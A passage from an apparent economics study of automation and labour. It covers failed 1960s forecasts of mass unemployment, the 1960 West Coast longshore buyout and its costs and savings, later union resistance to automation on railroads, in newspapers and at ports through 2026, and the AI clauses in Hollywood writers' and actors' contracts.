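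Bowen described how the cotton picker and other farm machinery pushed many Black families off the land and into cities. They arrived when growth was slow and factories were cutting the semiskilled jobs they might have taken. Even after two good years, the country had 700,000 fewer factory production and maintenance jobs in early 1966 than at the end of the Korean War. The commission warned that if nonwhite workers kept only their 1964 share of each occupation, their unemployment rate in 1975 would be more than five times the national rate. If they kept moving into better jobs at the recent pace, their rate would be about two and a half times the national rate, or roughly 7.5 percent at the assumed national rate of 3 percent.

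Black unemployment turned out somewhat lower relative to the national rate than forecast, but much higher in absolute terms. It was 14.8 percent in 1975 and still 12.3 percent in 1979, about twice the national rate. Michael and the commission had both anticipated the problem. It is hard to say how much of it was due to machines, because employers also discriminated, factories moved to suburbs and other regions, and recessions hit the newest employees first.

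Factory work declined later than the alarmed writers expected. The American Interest says that the number of manufacturing jobs began to fall around 2000, but payroll figures show that it peaked at 21.0 million in 1979 and was down to 18.5 million by 2000. Manufacturing's share of payroll jobs fell from 30 percent in 1964 to 14 percent in 2000, while factory output rose quickly and output per hour grew by nearly 3 percent a year. This looks rather like what the Ad Hoc Committee had predicted for the whole economy. But trade was also a cause, and some economists attribute most of the lost jobs to imports and outsourcing.

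Autor found that another group lost out after the recession of 1973 to 1975. Pay rose most for workers at the top and bottom of the pay range, while those in the middle, whose jobs were easier to automate, fell behind. A clerk who takes a worse-paid job in a shop still counts as employed, so total employment can't measure this harm. The commission was mainly concerned with the number of jobs and said little about it.

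By the time these losses came, the argument about automation was over. The public had feared machines when machines had fairly little effect, but now worried about other things. Politicians mostly blamed Japan, and later China and Mexico, for the closed factories, even when economists had evidence that machines were partly responsible.

### What one failed forecast can prove

The writers who raised the alarm in the 1960s claimed that machines would soon be able to do most routine work, that firms would install them quickly, and that the displaced workers would find nothing else to do. The result they predicted depended on all three claims. It didn't happen, so at least one of them was false, but we need other evidence to tell which. The failure of their forecast therefore doesn't show that later alarms are false too.

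One could defend Michael's forecast as early rather than wrong. The American Interest partly takes this view, suggesting that artificial intelligence may finally bring the white-collar automation that people expected in the 1960s. The defense is fair for his claim about what machines could do, because computers did take over much of the typing, filing and calculating he described, though some decades later than he expected. He still got the order of events right, which shows some understanding of the process.

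The reply works much less well for the claim about employment. If the alarmed writers had merely been early, jobs should have become scarce once the machines arrived. By 2000 American offices were full of computers, and unemployment was 4.0 percent. The link between cheaper office work and mass unemployment had failed, and a delay doesn't explain that. (Someone who checked in 1982, the year Michael had given, might have thought he was right, because unemployment was 9.7 percent. It was down to 5.3 percent by 1989.)

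Some arithmetic shows how far the evidence goes. Suppose a reader in 1964 gives even odds to the theory that 1960s technology will cause lasting mass unemployment before the end of the century. If the theory is right, there is a 90 percent chance of seeing such unemployment in 2000, and if it is wrong, there is a 10 percent chance. The reader then learns that unemployment in 2000 was low. The probability that the theory was right falls from 50 percent to:

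(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 10 percent

A different theory holds that mass unemployment will come only when machines can do nearly every task more cheaply than people. This theory also predicts low unemployment in 2000, because machines could not do that then. Low unemployment in 2000 is just as likely whether the theory is true or false, so it gives no reason to change the theory's probability. Experience since the 1960s is therefore strong evidence against the claim that partial automation soon ends most work, but almost no evidence about what happens when people have no task left that they can do more cheaply than machines.

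Any forecast that has no date can be defended as "early but not wrong." Heilbroner never gave a date, so nobody can show that he was mistaken. The official forecasts are hard to disprove for a similar reason. Rosenthal points out that the original BLS study tied its figures to whichever year in the mid-1970s matched its assumptions, not to 1975 alone. One of those assumptions was 3 percent unemployment, and no year in that decade came close.

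Dates also matter to anyone acting on a forecast. A 20-year-old typist in 1964 was 51 by 1995. Her job was safe for most of her career, so if Congress had restricted office computers in 1964 to protect it, the restriction would have had to survive about eight presidential elections before she needed it.

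## The West Coast longshore agreement of 1960

Unlike typists in 1964, the longshoremen who loaded and unloaded ships on the Pacific coast could keep machines out of their work, because their contracts and customs fixed how many men did each job and how much they lifted at a time. In October 1960 their union gave up most of these work rules in return for a $29 million fund. A bargain in which workers give up work rules or jobs for money or guarantees is called a buyout.

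In the agreement, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) sold concessions to the Pacific Maritime Association (PMA), which bargained for employers along the whole coast. The federal government had spent years trying to deport the union's president, Harry Bridges, as a communist.

### Sling loads, double handling and gangs of eight

Before containers, most general cargo reached the pier in sacks, boxes, bales and barrels. Longshoremen stacked it on a pallet or in a sling, a winch lifted it aboard, and other longshoremen in the hold stowed each piece by hand. *Effects of automation in the lives of longshoremen* (Weir, 2012) describes how men worked in pairs because most pieces were too heavy for one person, and how badly stowed cargo could shift at sea and endanger the ship.

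Longshoremen had unusual control over this work. After a coastwide strike in 1934, they elected the dispatchers in each port's hiring hall, who gave jobs first to the men who had worked least. Companies could not choose their own crews. Keesling (1979), in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*, reports more than 20 major port strikes and about 1,300 local stoppages between 1934 and 1948. The longshoremen won their most valuable work rules through these strikes and stoppages.

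One rule limited a sling load of many common goods to 2,100 pounds, so a 63,000-pound shipment took 30 lifts instead of the 15 it would have taken at 4,200 pounds. The limit protected men from dangerous loads and also set the pace of the whole job. Another rule required double handling. If a truck brought goods on a pallet, longshoremen had to unstack them on the pier and restack them on another pallet before loading. Rules also covered the size of a gang. By custom, each hold had eight men, four of whom worked while the other four drank coffee and played cards. Carlsson, in *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, says that most jobs needed only two or four men at a time.

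These rules made machines less profitable. A forklift that could carry two tons was of little use with a one-ton sling, and a machine that replaced four men saved no wages if the company still had to hire eight. The rules were a political limit that slowed mechanisation, and the union could enforce them without a law.

### Why the union decided to sell

The rules could not protect every job. Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement* gives the example of sugar. Unloading a ship full of bagged sugar took five gangs seven ten-hour shifts, or 6,650 hours of labour. After sugar began to travel loose on conveyor belts in 1942, unloading a ship took only 1,000 hours. A longshoreman from Hilo, in Hawaii, told Weir that his port had gone from 370 longshoremen to 35. The Hawaiian members saw this coming in about 1956 and asked Bridges to let them follow the containers inland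 and unload them there. He told them it would not work like that.

Keesling gives two further reasons for the change of policy. High labour costs were driving coastal cargo onto trucks and railways, and the union's leaders feared that the government might impose worse terms if they refused to change. Bridges also expected resistance to get harder with time. The Western Canadian Lumber Worker's *One Union's plan for automation* (1964) quotes him: "as machines become more efficient they become cheaper". A rule that costs an employer little today may cost a great deal once a cheap machine is available, and the employer will then fight harder to get rid of it.

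In 1957 a union study concluded that members could accept "the full use of labor-saving machinery" if a contract protected their welfare. The union's leaders informally decided to let the companies "buy out the property rights" that longshoremen had in their work rules. Treating the rules as property meant that an employer who wanted one removed had to pay the longshoremen, even if the rule was wasteful.

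An August 1959 contract provided for the first payment. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966), employers agreed to put $1.5 million into a fund over the first year, and the union agreed to permit labour-saving devices. The employers also promised to keep the registered workforce at its 1958 level, except for normal attrition. Gang sizes stayed the same while the two sides negotiated a permanent arrangement.

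Until May 1960 the employers had talked of sharing the gains from mechanisation. That month they instead offered a guaranteed wage in exchange for freedom to run the docks as they chose. The union accepted the idea, but the two sides took five more months to agree on what the employers would get and how much they would pay. One advantage of a fixed price was that nobody had to measure the gains. The PMA tried to measure them from 1960 to 1963 with elaborate records, then gave up because it couldn't separate the effects of better methods from those of changes in the kind of cargo.

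### The terms of 18 October 1960

The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) begins with what the employers gained. They could change methods of work, use labour-saving devices and stop hiring "unnecessary men". The main changes were these:

| Work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sling loads | 2,100 pounds at most for many goods | The old limit where conditions, crew and method had not changed; otherwise any safe load the employer ordered |
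| Cargo arriving on pallets | Longshoremen restacked it on the pier | No restacking unless the employer wanted it |
| Loading by hand | 8 men in the hold, often with 4 resting | 8 men, without the system of four on and four off |
| Unloading by hand | 8 men, often with 4 resting | 6 men |
| Handling by machine | 8 men | At least 4 men |

The sling-load clause protected less than it seemed to, because adding men or bringing in a machine counted as a change in operations, which allowed the employer to order heavier loads. Weir writes that not even the load limit survived. That is too strong as a description of the agreement's text, but it is probably fair about much of the work.

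An employer who introduced a new method had to discuss crew size with the union. If they could not agree, the employer could use the number he preferred while the dispute went through the grievance procedure, which could end with an arbitrator. Previously, a dispute could stop the new method until it was settled. Because the method now continued in the meantime, delay now favored the employer.

Men could stop work only over a genuine question of health or safety, and the union promised not to use safety as a "gimmick". The agreement also forbade "speed up", but defined it narrowly as an onerous workload on an individual. Higher output from machines, better organisation or the end of a work rule did not count as speed-up, so a longshoreman could complain that his own load was too heavy, but not that four men now did the work of eight.

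The union kept its monopoly on the work that remained. Employers could use fewer longshoremen, but they could not replace them with cheaper workers. In the Pacific Maritime Association's *Q&A General*, written for employers before ratification, an employer asks whether a ship's crew in Los Angeles can now open hatches and rig the gear, and the answer is no.

In return, the employers added $5 million a year for five and a half years to the original $1.5 million, making $29 million. They set aside at least $11 million to guarantee wages. If the longshoremen in a port averaged fewer than 35 hours a week over four weeks because of new machines or methods, each eligible man would receive $2.857 for every hour below that level, before deductions for other income. For example, if the men averaged 120 hours over the four weeks, 20 below the threshold of 140, the payment would be about $57. The guarantee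 did not cover hours lost because trade had declined.

Most of the rest went to retirement benefits. A longshoreman who reached 65 with 25 years' service received $7,920 on top of his pension. He could instead leave at 62 and draw the same sum at $220 a month for three years. The union and the employers could jointly order men to retire early, and each man then received another $100 a month until he was 65. Smaller benefits covered death and disability.

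The Bureau describes the whole settlement as prohibiting layoffs caused by automation, although the main text of the memorandum has no separate clause against layoffs. The workforce would shrink by attrition, and the retirement money was meant to speed this up.

The employers could also withhold up to $13,650 a day from the fund, about one day's share of the yearly $5 million, if the union or one of its locals defied a ruling or stopped work in breach of the agreement. The employers' risk was capped, because benefits would fall in proportion if the fund ran short.

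On the five-step scale of political limits, the agreement combined "make the user pay" with the condition that jobs could disappear only by attrition. But the employers owed the same $5 million however many machines they installed, so once they had signed, the charge gave them no reason to mechanise slowly.

### The price and the savings

The longshore contract covered about 17,000 employees in 1962. Spread over all of them, $5 million a year was $294 each, or about three weeks' basic pay at 35 hours a week. Many of them could not draw on the fund, so the average for those who could was higher. When the two sides distributed a surplus of $13 million in 1966, they paid $1,223 a man, which implies roughly 10,600 recipients. For a group that size, the yearly payment was about $470 each. (Keesling counts 8,726 longshoremen among the recipients. The others may have been clerks, whom the agreement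 also covered.)

The employers' savings depend on how many hours the same cargo would have taken at the old pace. In 1960, longshoremen handled 0.84 tons an hour, counting a ton of dry bulk cargo as a fifth of a ton. By 1965 they handled 1.09 tons. Keesling values the hours saved at each year's labour cost, and the same method gives these figures for single years:

| Year | Hours worked | Hours needed at the 1960 pace | Value of hours saved |
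|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 22.3 million | 22.4 million | $0.6 million |
| 1962 | 21.2 million | 23.6 million | $11 million |
| 1963 | 22.5 million | 25.9 million | $17 million |
| 1964 | 22.5 million | 28.0 million | $28 million |
| 1965 | 24.4 million | 31.9 million | $40 million |

Adding half of 1966 brings the employers' total savings to about $127 million by the end of the agreement, more than four times the $29 million they put in, for a net gain of about $100 million. Keesling cites a 1966 estimate of a $120 million net gain, while Carlsson puts the savings at about $200 million.

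The economist Paul Hartman made the most careful study of productivity. Keesling reports that Hartman found it had risen about 20 percent above the 1960 level by 1963 and about 32 percent by 1964. A simple count of tons per hour shows gains of 15 and 24 percent for the same years. By Hartman's figure, the work of 1964 would have taken 29.7 million hours at the old pace, so the employers saved about 7.2 million hours. At $5.08 an hour, they saved nearly $37 million in one year, or about $2,150 per worker, compared with a payment of $294 per worker.

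Some of these savings went into longshoremen's wages rather than profit, though the men would certainly have won some increases anyway. The basic wage rose from $2.82 an hour in 1960 to $3.38 in 1965, while the labour cost of a ton of cargo fell only slightly, from $4.94 to $4.85. Without the productivity gain, that cost would have been about $6.35 by 1965. Ships also spent less time in port, which saved the owners money that is not included in the table.

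Hartman thought the end of restrictive work rules was the most important source of the early gains. Containers still carried little of the coast's cargo, and Weir says traditional cargo provided most of the jobs until 1969. According to an article in Air Freight News, Bridges demanded in 1963 that the employers supply more forklifts and other machinery to relieve the men, and the employers resisted. They had bought the right to bigger loads and smaller gangs, so they could raise output without spending as much on equipment.

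The wage guarantee never paid out, because average hours never fell below 35 a week. Trade was growing, partly because of the war in Vietnam, and tonnage was 34 percent higher in 1965 than in 1960, so $13 million was left over. The other $16 million would have covered about 2,000 full retirement payments. The agreement therefore gave a large sum to a minority of older men, and most of the others got little from it besides the final bonus.

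### The men outside the bargain

The fund belonged to fully registered workers, the A men. In 1959, while negotiating the deal, the two sides also created a second class of regular longshoremen, the B men. Weir (1967) describes their position in *B Men and Automation*, a bitter attack on Bridges. B men paid dues but could not vote, and in San Francisco they sat in a separate part of the balcony at union meetings. They took the jobs A men left, usually the heaviest ones in the hold. Casual workers, hired by the day, chose after them and had no fringe benefits. Neither group could draw on the fund, nor could anyone who became an A man after 1960, although the cargo they handled helped pay for it.

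Longshoremen in the hold also suffered most from the end of the old work rules. They called the larger sling loads "Bridges loads". Citing a union bulletin, Weir reports that the accident rate rose 20 percent in the first year of the agreement, while the East Coast rate fell slightly. A single year's increase could have other causes, but heavier loads and smaller gangs would be expected to lead to more accidents.

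In 1963 the union and the employers expelled 82 B men from the San Francisco waterfront after secret hearings. More than four fifths of them were Black. Weir believed the expulsions frightened other B men into silence. The B men had the most reason to object to the agreement, but they had no vote on it and were the easiest to remove.

### The 1966 renewal and the strike of 1971

A men ratified the first agreement by about two to one. The only organised resistance was in Los Angeles, and Weir says employers broke it by sending ships to other California ports and bringing the cargo back by truck. In 1966, 42 percent voted against a second agreement. It lost in Los Angeles, Portland and Seattle but won in San Francisco, where pensioners could vote.

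The new agreement added $34.5 million over five years and raised the retirement bonus to $13,000. It also dropped the wage guarantee, which must have seemed unnecessary after nobody had used it for five years. Clause 9.43 let employers hire "steady men", skilled operators who worked for one company and no longer took their turn at the hiring hall.

Then containers spread, and trade stopped growing fast enough to make up for the work they eliminated. Between 1969 and 1970, tonnage stayed at just under 40 million while hours worked fell 19 percent, from 24.3 million to 19.7 million. The men had given up their guarantee just before they needed it. Steady men kept working long hours, while most of those who relied on the hall were down to about three days a week, according to Boyden's *Why the 1971-72 ILWU Strike Failed*.

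In July 1971 the longshoremen closed all 56 ports on the coast. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969–July 1975* (1974) identifies containers as the central issue. The union wanted its members to pack and unpack them near the ports, as the men from Hawaii had asked 15 years earlier, but much of that work had gone to warehouse workers in another union, the Teamsters. The strikers also wanted a guaranteed week and an end to steady men. Travis Johnston, in the *Journal of Labor and Society*, finds that the anger was strongest among younger members, who had never received their "share of the machine".

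President Nixon obtained a court order that sent the longshoremen back to work in October. In December they rejected the employers' last offer by 10,072 votes to 746, and in January they walked out again. They returned in February 1972 after 134 days on strike. By then, Congress had passed a bill to force the dispute into arbitration.

The strike's gains were modest. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Strike of 1971* (1972) shows that before the strike began, the employers had offered a first-year raise of 50 cents an hour and a 35-hour guarantee for A men. The final contract provided a raise of 72 cents and guaranteed 36 hours for A men and 18 for B men. A federal board that controlled wages then cut the raise to 42 cents, less than the original offer. The employers also agreed to pay $1 a ton on containers that outsiders packed near the ports, but a judge struck down the charge within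 months. An arbitrator limited the use of steady men but did not end it.

### Whether the union sold too cheaply

The agreement's admirers point to the men who kept their jobs. The UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and the Future of Dockwork at the San Pedro Bay Port* (2023) calls it a breakthrough. *Longshoremen in 1960 found a way to defend themselves* (2017), published by the California electrical workers' local IBEW 1245, holds it up as an example to the local's members. When the writer Harvey Swados criticised the plan, the union's defenders replied in Dissent's *The West Coast Longshore Contract* that he had left out its benefits. The contracts relied on attrition, and the workforce shrank gradually, from about 18,000 in 1958 to 13,000 in 1973. Registered men still have a pay guarantee. Few other workers in this period got as much in exchange for accepting machines as the longshoremen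 did, especially the older A men.

Critics object both to the price and to the sale itself. Boyden argues that the union was stronger than its leaders assumed. It had won a strike in 1948 despite a similar court order, and the East Coast dockers' union struck repeatedly in the same years and kept larger gangs. In his view, the extra profits helped pay for the containers that later eliminated most of the work. The writer Eric Hoffer, himself a longshoreman, said that his generation had "no right to give away, or sell for money," conditions that earlier men had won. A higher price would not have met Hoffer's objection, because much of the burden fell on younger and future longshoremen, who were not the ones selling.

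The savings support the critics' complaint about the price, because the fund was worth less than a quarter of what the employers saved, a poor share even allowing for higher wages. But nobody knew in 1960 how large the savings would be, and the employers took a risk that later proved profitable. In 1961 they paid in $5 million and, measured by tons per hour, saved almost nothing. The union could have protected itself with a payment that rose with productivity. At a quarter of the savings, for instance, the employers would have owed almost nothing for 1961 and $10 million for 1965. Both sides had found productivity difficult to measure, but even a rough formula, or a right to reopen the price after two or three years, would probably have brought in more.

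It is less clear that the union could have kept its rules. The failure of the 1971 strike doesn't show what a strike in 1960 would have achieved, because by 1971 the union had already sold most of its rules and the employers had containers in place. If the union had refused the agreement, high costs would also have driven more coastal cargo to trucks. The port of San Francisco would probably have lost its trade even without the agreement, because containers needed large yards and good rail links, which Oakland had across the bay. Carlsson instead blames the agreement for killing the port.

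The worst mistake may have been misjudging where the work would go. In *Strife on the Waterfront a Reaction to 1950s Technology*, Levinson (2012) points out that longshoremen had once tracked cargo, repaired equipment and planned how to load ships. Containers moved much of this work to computers and inland warehouses, which the agreement did not cover. Levinson thinks nobody could have foreseen this, but the longshoremen from Hawaii saw at least part of the problem in about 1956, when they asked to follow the containers.

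### What made a buyout possible

The longshoremen could sell their work rules because ships had to dock somewhere, and one union supplied the labour in nearly every port on the coast. Longshoremen in a single port lacked this power, as those in Los Angeles found when employers sent ships elsewhere. In 1971 even the whole coast had less of it, because Canadian members under a separate contract handled some of the diverted cargo. It also helped that the employers bargained as one association, so no company could avoid the charge and undercut the others.

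The union also had a closed list of workers. Boyden says it had frozen registration in 1948, so by 1960 both sides knew how many men had a claim, and many of those men were close to retirement. If anyone could have joined the list, new arrivals would have reduced each man's share, and attrition would not have shrunk the workforce. The closed list also made it easy to leave out B men and casuals.

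Growing trade kept the cost of the promises low. Between 1960 and 1965 output per hour rose 31 percent, but tonnage rose 34 percent, so there was slightly more work in 1965 than in 1960. If tonnage had stayed at its 1960 level, the men would have had only 18.2 million hours of work in 1965 instead of 24.4 million. The wage guarantee would then probably have cost a great deal, and the fund might have run out. Hours did fall in a similar way in 1970, after the guarantee had ended.

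Finally, a deal like this requires savings large enough to pay the workers and still leave the employer better off. The dock companies could pay $5 million a year because they were soon saving several times as much, and much of the saving came from changes that required no new equipment.

The invented radio factory met only the last condition. Its owner saved enough to pay the workers he laid off, but he could move production to another town or hire anyone he liked, and he might sell no more radios than before. The national commission relied partly on private bargaining to protect displaced workers, but workers in that position had little to bargain with.

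## Unions and rules that held machines back or kept jobs

Holdout power is the ability of a small group to delay deployment by withholding something the owner cannot quickly replace, such as labour, consent or a permit. The workers at the invented radio factory had little of it because their employer could manage without them, but some groups have had much more. Levinson recalls that a 2012 strike by a few hundred port clerks in Southern California affected about $1 billion of trade a day because thousands of dockworkers would not cross their picket lines. Schuler's *Strike Threat Looms at Eight Los Angeles, Long Beach Port Terminals* (2026) reported that in October 2026 port watchmen threatened a strike that could have disrupted eight terminals in the same harbour. The employers settled with them before it happened, according to The Maritime Executive's *LA/Long Beach Terminals Reach Deal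 With Union Watchmen to Avoid Strike* (2026).

A group with this power can try to keep a machine out, or it can accept the machine but insist on keeping the paid jobs. The radio factory's machines would save the owner $250,000 a year in wages. If the workers could block them for two years, the delay would cost him $500,000, so he should be willing to pay up to that much to start at once. If the workers instead insisted on keeping all 50 jobs, the machines would save him nothing and he would not buy them. But if the machines also saved $100,000 a year in materials, he might buy them and keep the 50 workers. A rule that protects jobs therefore keeps out machines that save only wages, but may barely slow those that have other advantages.

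### Firemen on diesels and printers in New York

Diesel locomotives burned less fuel than steam engines and needed fewer repairs, so railroads wanted them whatever crew they carried. Firemen tended the fire on steam engines, and diesels had no fire to tend. In 1937, when diesels were still rare, the railroads agreed with the firemen's union to carry a fireman on most of them anyway. By 1960 diesels had almost completely replaced steam, and the firemen were still aboard. The union said the firemen served as a second lookout, could take over if the engineer fell ill and were learning to drive. The railroads called the practice featherbedding, meaning pay for unnecessary work.

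In 1962 a presidential commission sided with the railroads in the dispute over firemen's jobs on freight trains and in rail yards. The union would not give way, and the railroads said they would impose new rules in August 1963, which would have set off a national strike. On 28 August Congress passed Public Law 88-108, which banned the strike and sent the dispute to arbitrators. It was the first time Congress had imposed arbitration on a private labour dispute in peacetime. That November the arbitrators let the railroads eliminate 90 percent of the firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. Men with less than two years' service could be dismissed with severance pay, those with two to ten years could be moved to other jobs, and those with more than ten kept their posts until they left. About 18,000 jobs disappeared over the next two years. The union tried to win them back when the arbitrators'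 award expired, and in 1972 it accepted that the remaining jobs would be cut by attrition.

The firemen thus kept their jobs for about 27 years but hardly delayed the machine's adoption. They lost those jobs because Congress would not tolerate their power to stop the nation's freight. The threat of a strike frightened the railroads, but it also gave politicians a reason to take the decision away from both sides.

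Newspaper printers in New York kept machines out. Automatic typesetting mostly saved wages, so publishers had little reason to buy it while they had to keep every printer. The printers' local, led by Bertram Powers, struck in December 1962, and the city's main papers stopped publishing for 114 days. The settlement let publishers use punched tape to set stock market tables, without layoffs, but the union kept most other automatic typesetting out for another decade. Papers in other cities began using computers to help set type in about 1963.

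In 1974 the New York Times and the Daily News reached an agreement, which ran until 1984, that let them automate their composing rooms in return for lifetime job guarantees for about 1,800 printers. The Times set its last pages in hot metal in July 1978. Counting from 1963, the printers had held out for about 11 years before the agreement. Younger people who might have become printers got nothing from it. Four of the city's seven big dailies had closed or merged by 1967, but it is hard to say how much the strikes and old equipment contributed, because television and the move to the suburbs also hurt the papers. Whatever the cause, a union has less bargaining power against a failing newspaper, because a long strike may close it for good.

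### Royalties and guaranteed pay on the East Coast docks

The International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), which represented dockers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts, resisted the container more than its West Coast counterpart did. In December 1959 the union and the New York employers sent the question of container payments to arbitration. The award of November 1960, reprinted in the current *Master Contract* between the ILA and the employers' United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), required carriers to pay a royalty on every ton in containers that non-ILA workers had packed or unpacked away from the pier. The rate was 35 cents on a conventional ship, 70 cents on a partly converted one and $1 on a ship fitted mainly for containers. From October 1961 either side could ask for a new rate if the effect on jobs had changed.

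Unlike the fixed sum that the West Coast union had accepted a month earlier, the royalty rose with container tonnage. According to Air Freight News' *Can a book written about the 1960s negotiations offer a path* (2023), West Coast ports handled 494,000 tons in containers in 1960 and 8.7 million in 1970. A royalty of $1 a ton there would have raised at most half a million dollars in 1960, when the employers were promising $5 million a year. By 1970 it could have raised $8.7 million, compared with about $6.9 million a year under the second West Coast agreement.

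The ILA won further royalties of $1 a ton in 1971 and 1977. Two of the three royalties still pay dockers a supplement to their wages, and the other pays for health care. With other charges, the total had reached $5.10 a ton by the 2010s. The two sides then cut the total to 55 cents for Caribbean trade at several southern ports, because carriers that used union labour were struggling to compete there.

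New York dockers also won a guaranteed annual income in return for smaller work gangs. From 1966 the guarantee covered 1,600 hours' pay a year, later rising to 2,080 hours, a full year's work. Levinson reports that a tax on containers was still funding payments to displaced New York dockers in 2005. By contrast, the West Coast guarantee of the 1960s lasted five and a half years.

The union also tried to reclaim work that containers had moved inland. Under rules dating from 1969, dockers had to pack or unpack many mixed loads at the pier if the work would otherwise have been done within 50 miles of the port. The Supreme Court accepted the rules under labour law in 1985, but the federal shipping regulator struck them down two years later, and the courts upheld its decision. Parts of the rules still appear in the current contract, including a $1,000 penalty for each container that dockers should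 have packed or unpacked but did not.

None of this preserved the number of jobs. Lincoln Fairley, a former research director of the West Coast union, found that the dock workforce on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts fell by 35 percent between 1960 and 1970, from 27,998 to 18,197. On the West Coast it fell by 10 percent, from 16,002 to 14,381. Fairley was hardly neutral, having helped negotiate the West Coast deal, and growing trade with Asia favoured West Coast ports. Still, there is little sign in these figures that resistance saved more jobs than the West Coast deal did, although the ILA's members received more money over a longer period.

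### The right to automate and the permit for Pier 400

West Coast employers obtained the right to automate in two stages. In 2002, after a ten-day port shutdown that ended when the White House obtained a court order, a new contract let employers replace clipboards with scanners and satellite trackers. The 2008 contract went much further. It recognised "fully mechanized and robotic-operated marine terminals" and acknowledged that they would displace longshoremen. In exchange, the longshoremen's union, the ILWU, got the work of maintaining and repairing the new machines. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Summary Letter* (2019) quotes a clause that forbids the union to interfere with labour-saving devices.

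The employers wrote that letter because the union had found a way to try to block automation outside the contract. APM Terminals wanted to automate Pier 400 in Los Angeles and needed a coastal construction permit from the port. The union's Local 13 appealed against the permit, and crowds of dockworkers disrupted the harbour commission's meetings. The employers called the appeal an "end-run" around the contract and pointed out that nobody in the union had ever used arbitration to challenge the right to automate. The company got its permit that summer, and Air Freight News later listed the terminal as one of three in the harbour with automated operations.

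The protest delayed the company by a few months at Pier 400, but it seems to have had a larger effect on other terminals. Journal of Commerce (2026) reported in May that union pressure had slowed automation in the two ports to "a snail's pace". One of its unnamed sources said that two more terminals might be far enough along to automate eventually, but that nothing further would happen without political change. The unofficial view at both ports was that an operator must now come to the commission together with the union. Long Beach Container Terminal did so, finished its project in 2021 and is widely considered the most efficient terminal in the harbour.

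Automated terminals are expensive, which may explain some of the delay. But the owners probably wanted to go faster, since they had paid for the right to automate and one had announced plans in 2021 that remained unfinished. The delay is probably several years for some terminals, but its length is uncertain because the sources are mostly people in the industry, who have an interest in blaming the union.

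The dockworkers' influence on local politicians is easier to explain. ILWU Locals 13, 63, and 94 (2026) report about 15,000 members combined, 53 percent of whom live within five miles of the Port of Los Angeles. The dockworkers have had less success at the state level. In 2020 the legislature ordered a study of port automation. For the study, a panel of ten, including the union, employers and both ports, met six times over 18 months, according to the UCLA Labor Center's *Automation and Dockwork Report* (2023). In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have barred automated port equipment from using the state's power grid.

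The union also fights for jobs working with the machines it has failed to stop. In December 2023 it claimed the work of applying "group codes", digital labels that sort containers into lists, at Pier 400, according to the Southern California Area Arbitration Panel's *Application of Group Codes at APM Terminals Pier 400* (2025). The union's clerks won the claim and compensation for lost work in November 2025, according to ILWU Local 63's *Local 63 Wins Yard Planning Arbitration at APMT Pier 400*. The employer kept using the software but had to let union members operate it.

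### The 2024 strike on the East and Gulf coasts

In October 2024 the ILA's dockworkers struck for three days. They went back after the employers offered a 62 percent raise over six years, which would lift the top hourly rate from $39 to $63, on condition that the two sides settled automation by 15 January. Fortune's *Dock workers reach agreement to end strike* (2025) reported that the main worry was semi-automated cranes. The union had said it would not accept even partial automation. Its members ratified the final contract in February 2025 with nearly 99 percent in favour.

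The contract, which runs to 30 September 2030, bars employers from developing fully automated terminals or using fully automated equipment to handle containers. It defines fully automated as "devoid of human interaction". The ban is narrow because it allows a crane that moves by itself for most of its cycle if a person controls part of it. It also predates this contract, since FreightWaves described the same definition when the union negotiated the previous one. The contract before that had no outright ban on any kind of automation, according to a Journal of Commerce article that Cello Square republished.

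The ban on remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes, which lift containers on and off ships, has no such loophole. Smaller cranes that stack containers in the yard may be operated remotely, but newly installed ones need at least one operator per machine whenever the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time. In many automated yards one person supervises several cranes, so this rule removes much of the wage savings. The owner still gains room for more containers on the same land.

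The contract sets out a procedure for any other new technology that affects jobs. The employer notifies the union and may not buy the equipment yet. Local negotiators have 120 days to agree on staffing. If they fail, a joint committee has 30 days, the dispute must go to arbitration within another 30, and the arbitrator must decide within 30 days of the end of the hearing. An employer that persists therefore waits about seven months, plus the length of the hearing, for a binding decision. The union can delay deployment but can't block it indefinitely. Delay favours the union here, whereas it favoured employers under the 1960 West Coast deal.

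An operator who breaks the rules owes $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is roughly what 32 full-time dockers earn at the current top rate of $54 an hour, so paying the fine might be cheaper for a terminal that could replace more than 32. A more serious threat is that the union may withhold labour if an operator refuses to acknowledge the violation.

The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6 Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology* quotes ILA president Harold Daggett claiming "full protections against automation", but it also cites press reports of a compromise. The contract's text supports the press reports. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*, written from the union side, states more precisely that the union kept its existing protections and added guaranteed jobs where partial automation comes in.

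In the first big dispute under the contract, the union sued the Virginia Port Authority in August 2025, claiming that the state's terminal company had installed automated stacking cranes in Norfolk without consulting the union. Virginia bars state agencies from bargaining with unions, and the authority argued that it did not have to recognise the contract. A federal judge dismissed the case in late February 2026, as Chirls reported in *Court dismisses longshore union lawsuit against Virginia ports over automation*. The reasons were largely technical and the union may file again, but the cranes are in place.

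### AI clauses for writers and actors

Hollywood's unions can hold up production by striking because studios need many writers and actors at once, and nearly all the established ones are members. In 2023 the Writers Guild of America (WGA) struck for 148 days and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, for 118, partly over artificial intelligence.

The Writers Guild of America's (WGA) 2023 contract prevents studios from using AI-generated scripts to reduce a writer's pay or credit, but it does not stop them from generating scripts. A company must tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material, and it can't require them to use AI, though they may choose to if the company agrees. The 2026 renewal, which runs to May 2030, keeps these terms. According to the WGA's summary, it adds that a company that licenses scripts to train a commercial AI system must notify the union and discuss the licence if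 asked, but does not have to pay the writers.

The actors' terms are more detailed because there are two kinds of imitation. A digital replica copies a real performer, and since 2023 a producer has generally needed that person's consent and has had to pay for its use. A "synthetic" is a generated character that resembles no identifiable actor, so there is nobody to ask. Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) sets out what changed in the contract that runs from July 2026 to June 2030:

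| Use of AI | 2023 contract | 2026 contract |
|---|---|---|
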